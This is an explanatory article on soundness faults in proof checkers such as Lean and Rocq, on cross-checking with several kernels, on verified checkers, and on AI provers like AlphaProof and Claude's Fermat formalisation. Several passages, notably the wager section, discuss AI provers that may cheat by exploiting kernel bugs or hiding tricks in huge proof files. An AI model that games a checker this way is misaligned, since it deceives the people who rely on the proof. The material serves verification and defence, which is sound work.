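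The developers then searched the kernel for similar mistakes. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code, including the two July fixes. Five of the changes fixed soundness bugs, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of the five bugs affected Comparator users who relied on the official kernel alone. One was the Collatz fault. In the other, the kernel failed to recognise that certain universe levels might turn out to be the level of propositions.

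Three more ways to prove False followed in Lean 4.34.0 (2026), released on 14 September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models. All required deliberately constructed input.

| Fault | Did other checkers have it? |
|---|---|
| the result of comparing two expressions depended on earlier comparisons | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| the kernel took a type for ordinary data when it could not tell whether it was a proposition | nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean4Lean is believed not to have the fault |
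| a counter in Lean's memory management could overflow | checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The first fault came from an attempt to save time. The kernel stored expressions it had found equal in groups. If it had matched a with b, and b with c, it treated a and c as equal without comparing them. But the kernel's equality test can fail on expressions that are in fact equal, so it might reject a = c when it compared them directly, yet accept it after matching each with b. Selsam's input used this to create a recursor whose type did not agree with how it computed. The repaired kernel stores only the pairs it has compared.

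The second fault was in how Lean's kernel checked whether something was a proof. In Lean, any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. One proof that "some number exists" may use the number 1 and another may use 2. If a definition could extract the number from each proof, then 1 would equal 2, because the proofs are equal. The kernel therefore forbids extracting data from a proof, and to apply this rule it must check whether it is dealing with one. In some cases the check could not reach a decision, and it returned "no" when the kernel should have rejected the expression.

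For a judge who runs two checkers, this fault is more worrying than the Collatz one, because both checkers made the same kind of mistake and a single false proof passed both. The Collatz proof had to combine two different faults, and it stopped working on nanoda after an update.

Version 4.34.0 also contains checks that were not needed to fix any known fault. For example, the kernel now type-checks the recursors it generates instead of accepting them unchecked.

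Rocq has had later faults. A Rocq module can switch off universe checking for its own contents, and Gilbert found a fault in how the setting is restored. According to VulnCheck, closing such a module restored the setting that the user sees but left the kernel's own copy off. Rocq would then report that checking was on while the kernel still accepted definitions that violated the universe rules. Yann Leray found another fault, which VulnCheck places in the guard checker. Rewriting one type into an equal one could change information that the guard checker relied on and did not check again. Version 9.2.0 has both faults. Maintainers for the Linux distribution Fedora closed the universe fault on 6 October with packages of Rocq 9.3.0, according to the bug report *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (Vasilev, 2026).

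### Should a kernel contain these features?

Paulson conceded that somebody might find a monstrous bug in Isabelle the next day, but he asked why the faulty code in the Collatz case was in a kernel at all. Isabelle and HOL Light also offer inductive types and recursive functions, but their kernels contain no code for either.

Rocq and Isabelle use different methods to define the factorial function, with f(0) = 1 and f(n + 1) = (n + 1) × f(n). Rocq's kernel accepts the definition after the guard checker approves it, and can then run it. In Isabelle, code outside the kernel constructs the function from simpler notions, roughly as a set of input-output pairs, and proves that it satisfies the two equations. The kernel checks each step of that proof. A bug in this outside code makes the proof fail, leaving the user without a factorial function, whereas a bug in Rocq's guard checker may let the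 user prove False. Paulson thinks only systems with proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel.

Defenders of type theory reply that they put computation into the kernel on purpose. A function in Lean or Rocq is a procedure that the kernel can run, which is why `rfl` proves 2 + 2 = 4. A function built as a set of pairs cannot be run this way. HOL Light's kernel does almost no computing, so code outside it has to turn every calculation into a series of inferences. Type theorists also want their definitions and proofs to contain programs that people can use. Finally, every proof assistant needs code to handle recursion, whether that code is inside the kernel or outside it.

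The last reply does not address Paulson's point, which is about what happens when the code is wrong. The argument about programs is not decisive either, because Isabelle can export programs from its definitions without keeping proof objects. The argument about computation is stronger, because computation matters for proofs by reflection, though Carneiro found these fairly rare in Lean.

Lean's history gives Paulson some support, because the Collatz fault was in the translation of nested inductive types, which Lean 3 did outside the kernel. In Lean 3, if the translation had lost a parameter, the kernel would still have had to check the resulting type.

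However, moving inductive types out of the kernel would not have prevented all the faults of 2026. Two of the three that Selsam reported concerned the comparison of expressions and the rule about extracting data from proofs, and a kernel can't omit either without changing Lean's logic. The circular definitions in Isabelle also show that a small set of inference rules does not guarantee soundness if the system lets users extend it carelessly.

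A judge checking an untrusted prover's work also needs a stored proof, which Isabelle normally doesn't keep. But checking a stored proof doesn't require a large kernel. Metamath's verifier, for example, is short. The choice is partly between long proofs that spell out every step and complicated checkers that fill steps in. When an AI system writes the proofs, their length is less of a burden on people than it used to be, which strengthens the case for the simple checker.

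### Faults below the kernel

A correct kernel can still give a wrong answer if the software that runs it is faulty. Compiled Lean programs depend on a *runtime*, C and C++ code that manages memory and handles input. The official kernel uses it too.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an April 2026 test of the Lean version of zlib that de Moura had presented as an example of verified software. One of its main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file smaller than one gigabyte. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then told the agent to find bugs. The agent used *fuzzing*, which means giving a program huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs until something breaks.

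After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the part of the program that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. It accepted a false file size and ran out of memory. The second was in the runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the calculated size exceeded the largest number the runtime could store and wrapped around to a small one. The program then wrote far more data than the block could hold.

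The author did not turn this bug into a false proof. Selsam's third report, in September, showed that a runtime bug can lead to one. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and reuses the memory when the count reaches zero. The count has 32 bits, and a crafted input could push it past its maximum. The runtime could then reuse memory that the kernel was still reading, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory this produced a proof of False. The exploit did not depend on any error in the logic or in the kernel's rules as written. The repaired runtime freezes a count that overflows and never reuses that object's memory.

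Libraries and compilers can have similar faults. Lean relies on GMP, a widely used library for large numbers. Since version 4.34.0, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or later because bugs in earlier versions could lead to unsound results in rare cases. One of the six unfixed bugs on Coq's list affects very large records and functions and comes from a problem in the OCaml compiler. Native evaluation requires trusting more compiled code.

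A proof checker also depends on the processor it runs on. In a message about operating systems to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out that formal proofs gave no defence against Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws made public in 2018, because the processors did not behave as people's models assumed. Those flaws let one program read another's secrets, which would not make a checker accept a bad proof. A processor that calculated wrongly could, in principle, cause that. But a random error is far more likely to crash the checker or make it reject a good proof, and the judge can run the check again on a different machine.

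### Has a library lost a theorem?

No theorem accepted into a major library seems to have been withdrawn later because of a kernel fault. Judging by the faults found, an honest mistake would get through only if the author stumbled on a rare combination of features and the fault helped with exactly the step that was wrong. Lean's developers say the three September faults do not matter for a project that only processes its own ordinary code.

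Coq's library of sets assumed propositional extensionality, which Lean calls `propext`. The developers learned much later that this axiom contradicted the guard condition, the rule Coq then used for recursion. The library had therefore been inconsistent since its introduction in version 6.1, and strictly speaking, no proof that used the axiom established anything. The developers tightened the guard condition in October 2014. The list of critical bugs rates the contradiction as unlikely to have been exploited by chance and mentions no lost theorems.

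A few of the listed faults were more likely to arise in practice. The error in multiplying large integers made every calculation of a certain kind wrong on 32-bit computers, so even a proof written in good faith could have been invalid if it depended on such a calculation. Coqchk did not have this fault.

After a repair, people can recheck a library with the corrected kernel. Any proof that depended on the fault will fail, and its author can look for another. Brossard recommends this rechecking for organisations that use Lean for security. It matters most for proofs from untrusted provers, which may have been searching for the fault. The judge should keep the exported proofs he has accepted, so that he can recheck them when a new fault becomes known.

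## Using several checkers, and proving checkers correct

A judge who has kept an exported proof can give the file to several checkers and accept the theorem only if they all accept it. If a fault in one checker's kernel lets an invalid proof through, another checker may still reject it. The judge can also look for a checker that has been proved correct, so that he doesn't have to rely on different programs having different faults.

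### The Lean Kernel Arena

In January 2026, Joachim Breitner of the FRO announced the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests checkers on exported proofs. By late February it had five checkers: the official kernel, a small kernel by Breitner, an unfinished one in Python, Lean4Lean and nanoda. In late November it listed 36 entries. Rust was the most common language, with 13 entries, and there was one each in COBOL, x86 assembly and TeX, a typesetting language.

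Each entry is run on 277 tests. It must reject the 97 that are invalid and accept the 150 that are valid. The other 30 are corner cases that don't count towards the score. About half of the tests form a tutorial for people writing a checker. These tests cover one feature of Lean's logic at a time, starting with simple definitions and ending with quotients. Other tests measure speed or recreate past faults, including the one behind the Collatz "disproof". The largest tests are whole libraries such as mathlib.

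The site ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, and only then by how many valid ones they reject. A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks. Crashes and timeouts also count as declining, so a checker can avoid wrong acceptances without being able to judge much. These were the results for the invalid proofs:

| Result on the 97 invalid proofs | Entries |
|---|---|
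| rejected all of them | 15 |
| accepted none, but declined some | 12 |
| accepted at least one | 9 |

Some individual scores show how much the entries vary.

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| official kernel, version 4.35.0 | 97 of 97 | 150 of 150 |
| nanoda | 97 | 148, declined 2 |
| Lean4Lean | 97 | 143, rejected 7 |
| the TeX checker | 80, declined 17 | 100, declined 50 |
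| the Python checker | 93, accepted 4 | 148, declined 2 |

Nanoda's perfect score on invalid proofs may slightly overstate how well it detects them. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the site cannot distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so it records both as rejections.

All these figures will change. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* warns that results are comparable only within one round of testing, because the checkers, tests and Lean version all change between rounds.

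A perfect score means that a checker has none of the faults the tests cover, but it is much weaker evidence that the checker has no undiscovered faults. The test for the Collatz fault, for example, exists only because Kumar had already exploited that fault. Still, Breitner reported in February, in the discussion thread Lean Kernel Arena, that writing the tests had already exposed problems in both Lean4Lean and nanoda.

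A harder problem, raised in the same thread, is that Lean has no complete specification apart from the official kernel. At the launch, nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions, though the official kernel rejects them. James Hanson doubted that this mattered for soundness. Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove False but thought checkers should still agree where possible. Chris Bailey added the missing check to nanoda the same day. Such changes make the checkers easier to compare, but a developer who settles every doubtful case in a new checker by copying the official kernel may also copy its mistakes.

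### Independent programs and ports

Two checkers are useful together only if they tend to make different mistakes. Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust as a separate implementation, with its own data structures and memory management. Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a port that translates the design of the official C++ kernel into another language. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* states that Lean4Lean probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". The Collatz fault was one of the bugs they shared.

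But a checker's origin is only a rough guide to its faults. nanoda shared the September fault with the official kernel, while Lean's developers say Lean4Lean did not have it. If they are right, Lean4Lean would have protected the judge in that case even though it is a port of the official kernel, and nanoda would not have, even though it was written independently.

The site lists more entries than there are independent kernels. The official kernel appears twice, as a stable release and as a nightly build, and Kefir appears twice because its author compiled the same version for two platforms. Another entry, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, started as a copy of nanoda and tested a shortcut for comparing expressions that contain proofs. It was listed earlier in the year but was gone by November. A judge who ran both nanoda and this copy would gain little from the second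 run.

Programs can also share a fault because their programmers overlooked the same thing. A checker must generate the recursor for each inductive type itself, because a made-up recursor could prove anything. Nanoda used to examine only the recursors that belonged to an inductive type in the file, so it accepted a recursor that belonged to none. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "orphan-rec"* records that Nanoda was fixed, and that three other checkers still had the fault at the end of August. None of the 36 entries accepted the test in November.

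### What a second checker is worth

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 1,000 adversarial submissions. If their failures are independent, both accept a given adversarial submission with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's failures are shared, so that whatever fools one checker in this way also fools the other. These shared failures have probability 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002. The remaining failures are independent and add only 0.0008 × 0.0008, which is less than a millionth. The total is about one in 5,000. In general, if each checker fails with probability p and a share s of its failures are common to both, a bad submission passes both with probability

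sp + ((1 − s)p)².

The last column of the table assumes a prover that makes 10,000 separate attempts.

| Share of failures in common | Chance that one bad submission passes both | Chance that at least one of 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | 10% |
| 20% | about 1 in 5,000 | 87% |
| all | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

The first term, sp, soon dominates. Even if only one failure in a hundred is shared, the second checker gives less than a tenth of the protection it would give if the checkers failed independently. A third checker with the same shared failures hardly helps, since one bad submission in 5,000 still passes all three. The judge would do better to replace one of the checkers with a less similar one.

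### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority result. In their calculations, they assumed that the programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

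Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without working together. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, roughly ten times as many as if the versions had failed independently. On a few inputs, eight versions failed.

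Different programmers made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because they had copied from one another. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate reliability by assuming that versions fail independently, though they did not conclude that extra versions were useless.

In the Arena results, checkers also tended to fail on the same tests. Nine checkers accepted invalid proofs, 29 times in total. These errors affected 14 of the 97 tests, whereas errors spread at random would have affected about 25. Six of the nine checkers accepted the same invalid proof, which concerns the recursor of a nested inductive type. Judging by the test names, 21 of the 29 errors involve recursors or nested inductive types, as did the official kernel's Collatz fault.

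Some of this overlap has a simpler explanation, because the nine include two versions of one program and two more with closely related names. The tests are also far from a random sample of what a prover might submit. Even so, the pattern suggests that people who write Lean checkers find the same parts of the logic difficult.

### Can a prover fool every kernel at once?

De Moura has argued that fooling all of Lean's kernels at once is fundamentally harder than fooling one. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) also argued for having several kernels because when two disagree, they expose bugs "that neither would catch alone".

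De Moura is probably right when the faults are unrelated. The prover has to submit a single file, and it can't simply include a separate trick for each kernel, because each kernel would normally reject the tricks meant for the others. Kumar's Collatz proof got around this only because the trick for nanoda was in a place that the official kernel ignored. To fool five unrelated kernels, a prover would need five faults that were all unrepaired at the same time and could all be exploited in the same file.

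The argument fails when the kernels share a fault, as the official kernel and nanoda did in September. So "harder" is right, but "fundamentally" is too strong, because the added difficulty depends on how different the kernels are. If people start using the same AI model to write several checkers, those checkers may become more alike than their number and languages suggest.

All the kernels also share some things that reruns cannot test. They implement the same logic, check the same formal statement, and read a file produced by the same export program. An error in that program could make all of them give a wrong result.

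Most judges will run no more than the two kernels that Comparator offers. According to Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.32.2, the FRO promised after the Collatz case to invest in more independent checkers.

Adding checkers can also hurt honest provers, because a judge who requires every checker to accept a proof will sometimes reject good ones. Lean4Lean rejects seven valid tests on the site, including a real project of 1.5 gigabytes. The judge can instead choose two or three checkers with different origins and investigate any disagreement. The proof may be fine if one checker ran out of time, but if it reported a badly formed declaration, he should not accept the theorem until somebody can explain the disagreement.

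### Proving a checker correct

Since a checker is a program, people can state exactly what it should do and prove that it does so. There are two separate theorems to aim for:

- The checker follows the rules. If it accepts a proof, a correct derivation of the statement exists.
- The rules are sound. Whatever has a correct derivation is true, or at least the rules never lead to a contradiction.

Proving the second theorem, unlike the first, requires assuming something stronger than the logic in question, because of Gödel's limit.

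*Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (John Harrison, 2006) describes HOL Light's logic inside HOL Light itself, an approach known as "HOL in HOL", and proves two results that come as close to self-verification as Gödel's theorem permits. Ordinary HOL Light proves that its logic is consistent once the axiom that gives it an infinite type is removed. HOL Light with an extra axiom that provides larger sets proves that the full logic is consistent. Harrison left out the rules for adding definitions, which later work by Kumar and others included.

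Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, has the most extensive correctness proof. It is a copy of HOL Light written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. They proved that every theorem exported by the running machine code is valid in higher-order logic. Provers with the LCF architecture normally depend on an unverified programming language to stop other code from forging theorems, but Candle's proof covers the language, the compiler and the code that manages memory. Kumar's Collatz "disproof" was partly an advertisement for this approach, since his company uses Candle.

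MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, does something similar for Rocq's much larger logic. It contains the typing rules, written in Rocq, and a type checker with a proof that it accepts a term exactly when the rules allow it. In *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021), Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf formalised Isabelle's general framework and built a verified checker for its proof terms. They ran the checker on several logics and libraries, but it was slow.

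Carneiro and other members of the Lean community are also trying to prove in Lean that Lean4Lean follows the rules of Lean's type theory. The formalisation still has only placeholders for the last few parts, including nested inductive types. Carneiro also designed the verifier for his own system, Metamath Zero, to be simple enough to prove correct down to the individual processor instructions. He described the processor and stated the theorem, but the full proof seems to be unfinished.

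| Project | What it proves | What it assumes | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL in HOL | HOL Light's logic is consistent | an extra axiom for larger sets | definitions and the actual OCaml program |
| Candle | the machine code exports only valid theorems | a set theory strong enough to interpret the logic, and an accurate model of the processor | the hardware, and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the proof |
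| MetaRocq | the checker accepts exactly what the typing rules allow | that computation in Rocq's logic always ends | the guard checker, modules and some other features |
| Nipkow and Roßkopf | the checker accepts only correct derivations in Isabelle's framework | that Isabelle/HOL, which checked the proof, is right | whether the user's axioms are consistent, and the compiler |
| Lean4Lean | so far, only parts of the claim that the checker follows Lean's rules | some unproved properties of Lean's type theory | nested inductive types, the compiler and Lean's runtime |
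| Metamath Zero | when finished, that the machine code accepts only provable theorems | an accurate model of the processor | the hardware, and the truth of the user's axioms |

Several known faults lie in parts that these proofs do not cover. MetaRocq would not have prevented the two guard checker faults that Stérin found with Claude's help, because it leaves the guard checker out. If such a fault lets in a function that never stops, MetaRocq's main assumption is also false. The placeholders in Lean4Lean's formalisation concern the same feature as the Collatz fault. A finished proof about Lean4Lean would still not cover the overflowing counter that Selsam reported in September, since Lean4Lean runs on Lean's runtime. Of the finished checkers in the table, only Candle has a guarantee that extends to the machine code.

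Checking these proofs can be circular. People use Lean to check the proof about Lean4Lean, so a fault in Lean's kernel could let a faulty correctness proof through. This is not very likely when the authors are honest, because the fault would have to affect the exact step where the proof is wrong. If an untrusted AI wrote the correctness proof, however, the judge would have to treat it like any other submission and check it with several kernels.

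Candle has the strongest guarantee, but it checks HOL Light proofs, while most AI provers write in Lean and depend on mathlib. None of the available Lean checkers has a finished proof of correctness yet.

### Translating proofs into a simpler logic

One way to close this gap is to translate Lean proofs into a logic with a smaller or verified checker. The translator can be large and unreliable when translating the proof, because the second checker will usually reject a bad translation of a valid proof. But the translator also has to translate the theorem's statement, and if it makes the statement weaker or trivial, the second checker could accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The judge therefore has to read the translated statement or trust that it is right.

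Dedukti, developed mainly by French researchers, is a checker built to work with many logics. Its core has functions and types that can depend on values, and users add computation rules that describe a particular logic. People have used it to recheck proofs from HOL Light, Rocq, Isabelle and other systems, and to move proofs between them. The judge has to trust the added rules as well as the core, because a bad set of rules can make the logic inconsistent. Lean proofs are hard to translate because Lean's kernel treats so many different expressions as equal. A simpler logic may need an explicit proof wherever Lean's kernel just computes, which can make the translated file much larger.

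Breitner's lean-inductive-models replaces complicated inductive types, a difficult part of Lean, with constructions from simpler ones, much as Isabelle does outside its kernel. If the translation loses a parameter, as Lean's kernel did in the Collatz case, the construction should lack the required properties, and the simpler checker should reject it. A verified kernel for the simpler logic would then be enough to check the result, but nobody has finished one yet.

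The site's entry `ind-models` appears to be this program. It rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones, and it checked mathlib in 36.0 minutes, compared with 33.7 for the official kernel. If the entry is this program, translating inductive types adds little to checking time.

### A wager on the next false proof

In September 2026 two people who work with formal methods made a public bet of $256, to go to a charity of the winner's choice. Max, who also works in cybersecurity, bet that a flawed AI-generated Lean proof would mislead experts within a year. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, bet that it would not. For Max to win, the proof must meet all these conditions:

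1. Someone posts or publishes it within a year.
2. It passes Comparator.
3. At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing it.
4. They still need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw.

The flaw may be a fault in Lean or a subtle error in the formal statement.

Max's case is mostly about incentives. AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean, because its checkers can grade proofs automatically. This kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. He also thinks the models are improving quickly and are misaligned in subtle ways. His work in security has taught him to expect attacks from unlikely directions, such as Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of the chip. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models were asked to look for the soundness bugs they found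 or came across them while trying to earn rewards.

Thomas agrees that people will find more soundness bugs in Lean and that AI systems will exploit them, but he is betting that experts will notice quickly. Lean gives them many ways to inspect a suspicious proof, and a trick that fools the kernel will often behave oddly elsewhere. For example, the elaborator rejects the malformed declaration from the Collatz proof. Code that tampers with Lean also has to use a few distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. Once Comparator has exported a proof, experts can examine the file without running any of the prover's code.

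His main worry is file size, because reviewers can read a short file closely, but a model can hide a small trick among millions of lines. He also admits that he has said little about errors in the formal statement. This seems to be the weakest part of his case, because inspecting the input to a correct kernel doesn't help if the theorem was formalised wrongly. Reviewers have taken much longer than 48 hours to find some misformalisations, though a famous theorem would attract more attention than a benchmark problem.

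The Collatz "disproof" came before the bet, so it does not count. Reviewers who looked at it, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat before they knew the exact fault, so the three days between its publication and Gopinathan's diagnosis may not mean that 48 hours is an easy target. The bet runs until September 2027, and no proof that meets its terms seems to have appeared.

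## What has been accepted from AI provers

Mathematicians have accepted many formal proofs from AI systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first of these provers to become widely known. In July 2024, the company announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils in each country (Google DeepMind, 2024). Sixteen months later, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the full method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describing how AlphaProof searches, how they trained it and how they checked its proofs.

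### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a single-player game. A position consists of the goals still to prove and the hypotheses available for each. A move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new position, and the game ends when no goals remain or time runs out.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads each position, proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Its output guides a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. At each position, the search follows the tactic a with the highest value of

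Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

P(a) measures how strongly the network recommends tactic a. N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried a, and c is a factor that grows slowly with N. Q(a) equals γ^(T − 1), where T is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1. If γ = 0.9, Q is 1 when one step remains and about 0.35 when eleven remain. The second term favours tactics that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried, so the search doesn't spend all its time on a promising first idea.

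Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which must be proved. AlphaProof's search first tries the one that looks hardest. That makes sense, because if it can't prove that one, any time spent on the others is wasted.

### What Lean's verdict does in training

AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, which favours short proofs. When a proof splits, only the longest branch counts, so branches of 3 and 7 tactics give a total of −7 instead of −10. Lean's verdict is not itself the reward, but it determines which attempts the network learns from. Only attempts that Lean has verified as proofs or disproofs go into the training data.

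This is close to the simplified training procedure in which any trick for getting bad proofs past the checker soon becomes dominant, so the team needed a good checker. During the search, the system discards any tactic whose result contains `sorry` or has the wrong type. But the search relies on two private axioms that are false, and a finished proof that depended on either would be worthless. One axiom proves anything, and the system uses it to close the other goals so that it can work on one at a time. The other lets the system replace a goal with its negation when it tries to disprove a statement.

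The team therefore ran every finished proof or disproof through the ordinary Lean program again, in a file with the complete statement, and confirmed with a custom command that each used only the three standard axioms. This corresponds to the second of the four checks in the Lean manual and involves no external checker. But AlphaProof supplies only tactics, so it has fewer ways to tamper with a file than a prover that writes the whole file.

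### Eighty million training statements

People had formalised far too few problems to train such a system. The team fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about 1 million ordinary problems into Lean, usually in several versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. The fine-tuning data started with some 2,500 translations by experts. To get more examples, the team had the model translate problems that already had a trusted formal version, and kept the translations that AlphaProof proved equivalent to that version.

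On 50 Olympiad problems, experts judged 60 percent of the final model's translations correct, but only a third of the combinatorics translations. No judge should accept translations this unreliable, but they were good enough for training, where a statement doesn't have to match the original problem. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, so AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving it, and Lean certifies the result either way.

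The translation took about 100,000 processor-days on Google's specialised AI chips. The main training took about another 80,000, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days.

### Learning during the test

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it is given the problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the formal statement, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original together until it proves the original or runs out of time.

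The extra computation raised the score on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates. AlphaProof solved 27.9 percent with two minutes on one chip per problem, 39.4 percent with twelve hours, and 56.1 percent with 500 chip-days of practice per problem. The judge doesn't have to examine the variants, because the final check concerns only the original statement.

### The 2024 Olympiad

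The team froze AlphaProof's settings and stopped its main training before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then formalised the five problems outside geometry by hand. They had consulted the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate problems into formal language. The experts failed to formalise problem 5 on the first day. In a side experiment, the Gemini translator formalised problems 1, 2 and 6 correctly.

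Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, so their formal statements left a blank for the answer. Problem 1, for instance, was to find all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. Gemini produced 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof tried to refute them. The correct answer to Problem 1 is the even integers, and the candidate "all integers" fails for α = 1 and n = 2 because 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2.

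| Problem | Subject | Wrong candidates refuted, with 10 minutes for each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | 99% | AlphaProof proved it |
| 2 | number theory | 98% | AlphaProof proved it |
| 3 | combinatorics | no answer to find | unsolved |
| 4 | geometry | – | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it |
| 5 | combinatorics | – | unsolved |
| 6 | algebra | 7% | AlphaProof proved it |

Each of the three proofs took two to three days of practice, far longer than contestants get. Only five contestants solved problem 6. The two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

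The kernel certified that three formal statements, with their answers filled in, follow from Lean's axioms. DeepMind's experts were responsible for ensuring that those statements matched the problems. Two outside mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, applied the official marking rules and gave every solved problem full points. Lean was not used for problem 4. The paper includes the three Lean proofs, so anyone can recheck them with tools built after 2024.

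### Gauss and sphere packing

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal balls is the densest in eight dimensions. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalise the proof in Lean. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., carried out the final stages of the formalisation in February 2026.

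For dimension 8, the human team had already written a blueprint, a detailed plan of the proof, and translated parts of it into Lean with `sorry` in the gaps before Gauss started. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, Gauss helped to finish dimension 8 in five days, and dimension 24, a larger result with no such preparation in Lean, took two weeks. Auguste Poiroux, who worked with Gauss, told Scientific American that for dimension 24 they gave it only the published paper. The judge would therefore have to read more for dimension 24, because he can't assume that people had already settled the definitions.

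Reports of the formalisation's length differ. Scientific American gives about 120,000 lines for dimension 24, while EPFL gives more than 200,000. Math, Inc. (2026) explains that the formalisation peaked at 500,000 lines before Gauss tidied the code and cut it to about 200,000. The theorems stayed the same, so line count is a poor measure of how much mathematics a formal proof contains.

Hariharan's team confirmed the result for dimension 8, but the way Math, Inc. handled the work caused some bad feeling. According to the team's account, hosted by the Lean community, the company first showed them that Gauss had filled 30 gaps, including an integral they had struggled with for months. The company contributed some of these proofs, then stopped communicating for more than two months while Gauss finished the work. Hariharan had meant to leave part of the project for a student's undergraduate thesis.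 Poiroux conceded that in the excitement they had not fully considered the consequences, and Math, Inc. now works with Hariharan and other experts.

### Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A much larger formal proof followed in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents proved the theorem in eleven days. The version Anthropic checked has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of mathlib. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take about 150 days.

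The proof follows the known argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. People chose the goal, wrote its one-line formal statement and occasionally told the agents what to do first. The agents wrote everything else, including the intermediate statements. Fermat's Last Theorem suits this arrangement unusually well, because its statement needs no advanced definitions. In Lean it can look like this:

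```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

A judge can read this in a minute and doesn't have to read any of the intermediate statements, some of which were wrong at first. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it held, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case. Such a mistake wastes time but can't make the final theorem false.

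The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes the theorems that proof depends on, so these checks alone can't rule out two theorems relying on each other. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, the work therefore still needed an end-to-end check, and one agent told its readers to call the result provisional until that check was done.

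Anthropic's team carried out these checks:

1. They recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform.
2. They built everything as one Lean project, in which a theorem can use only earlier ones. The build fails if the final theorem contains a gap or uses anything beyond the three standard axioms. It also derives mathlib's own version of the statement.
3. They ran Comparator with a reference file that imports only mathlib.
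4. They ran nanoda, with small published changes to make it faster, and it accepted every declaration.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, reviewed the proof and endorsed it in Anthropic's announcement. Others can repeat the checks because the files are public, but a clean build takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory, so most judges would have to rely on someone else's run.

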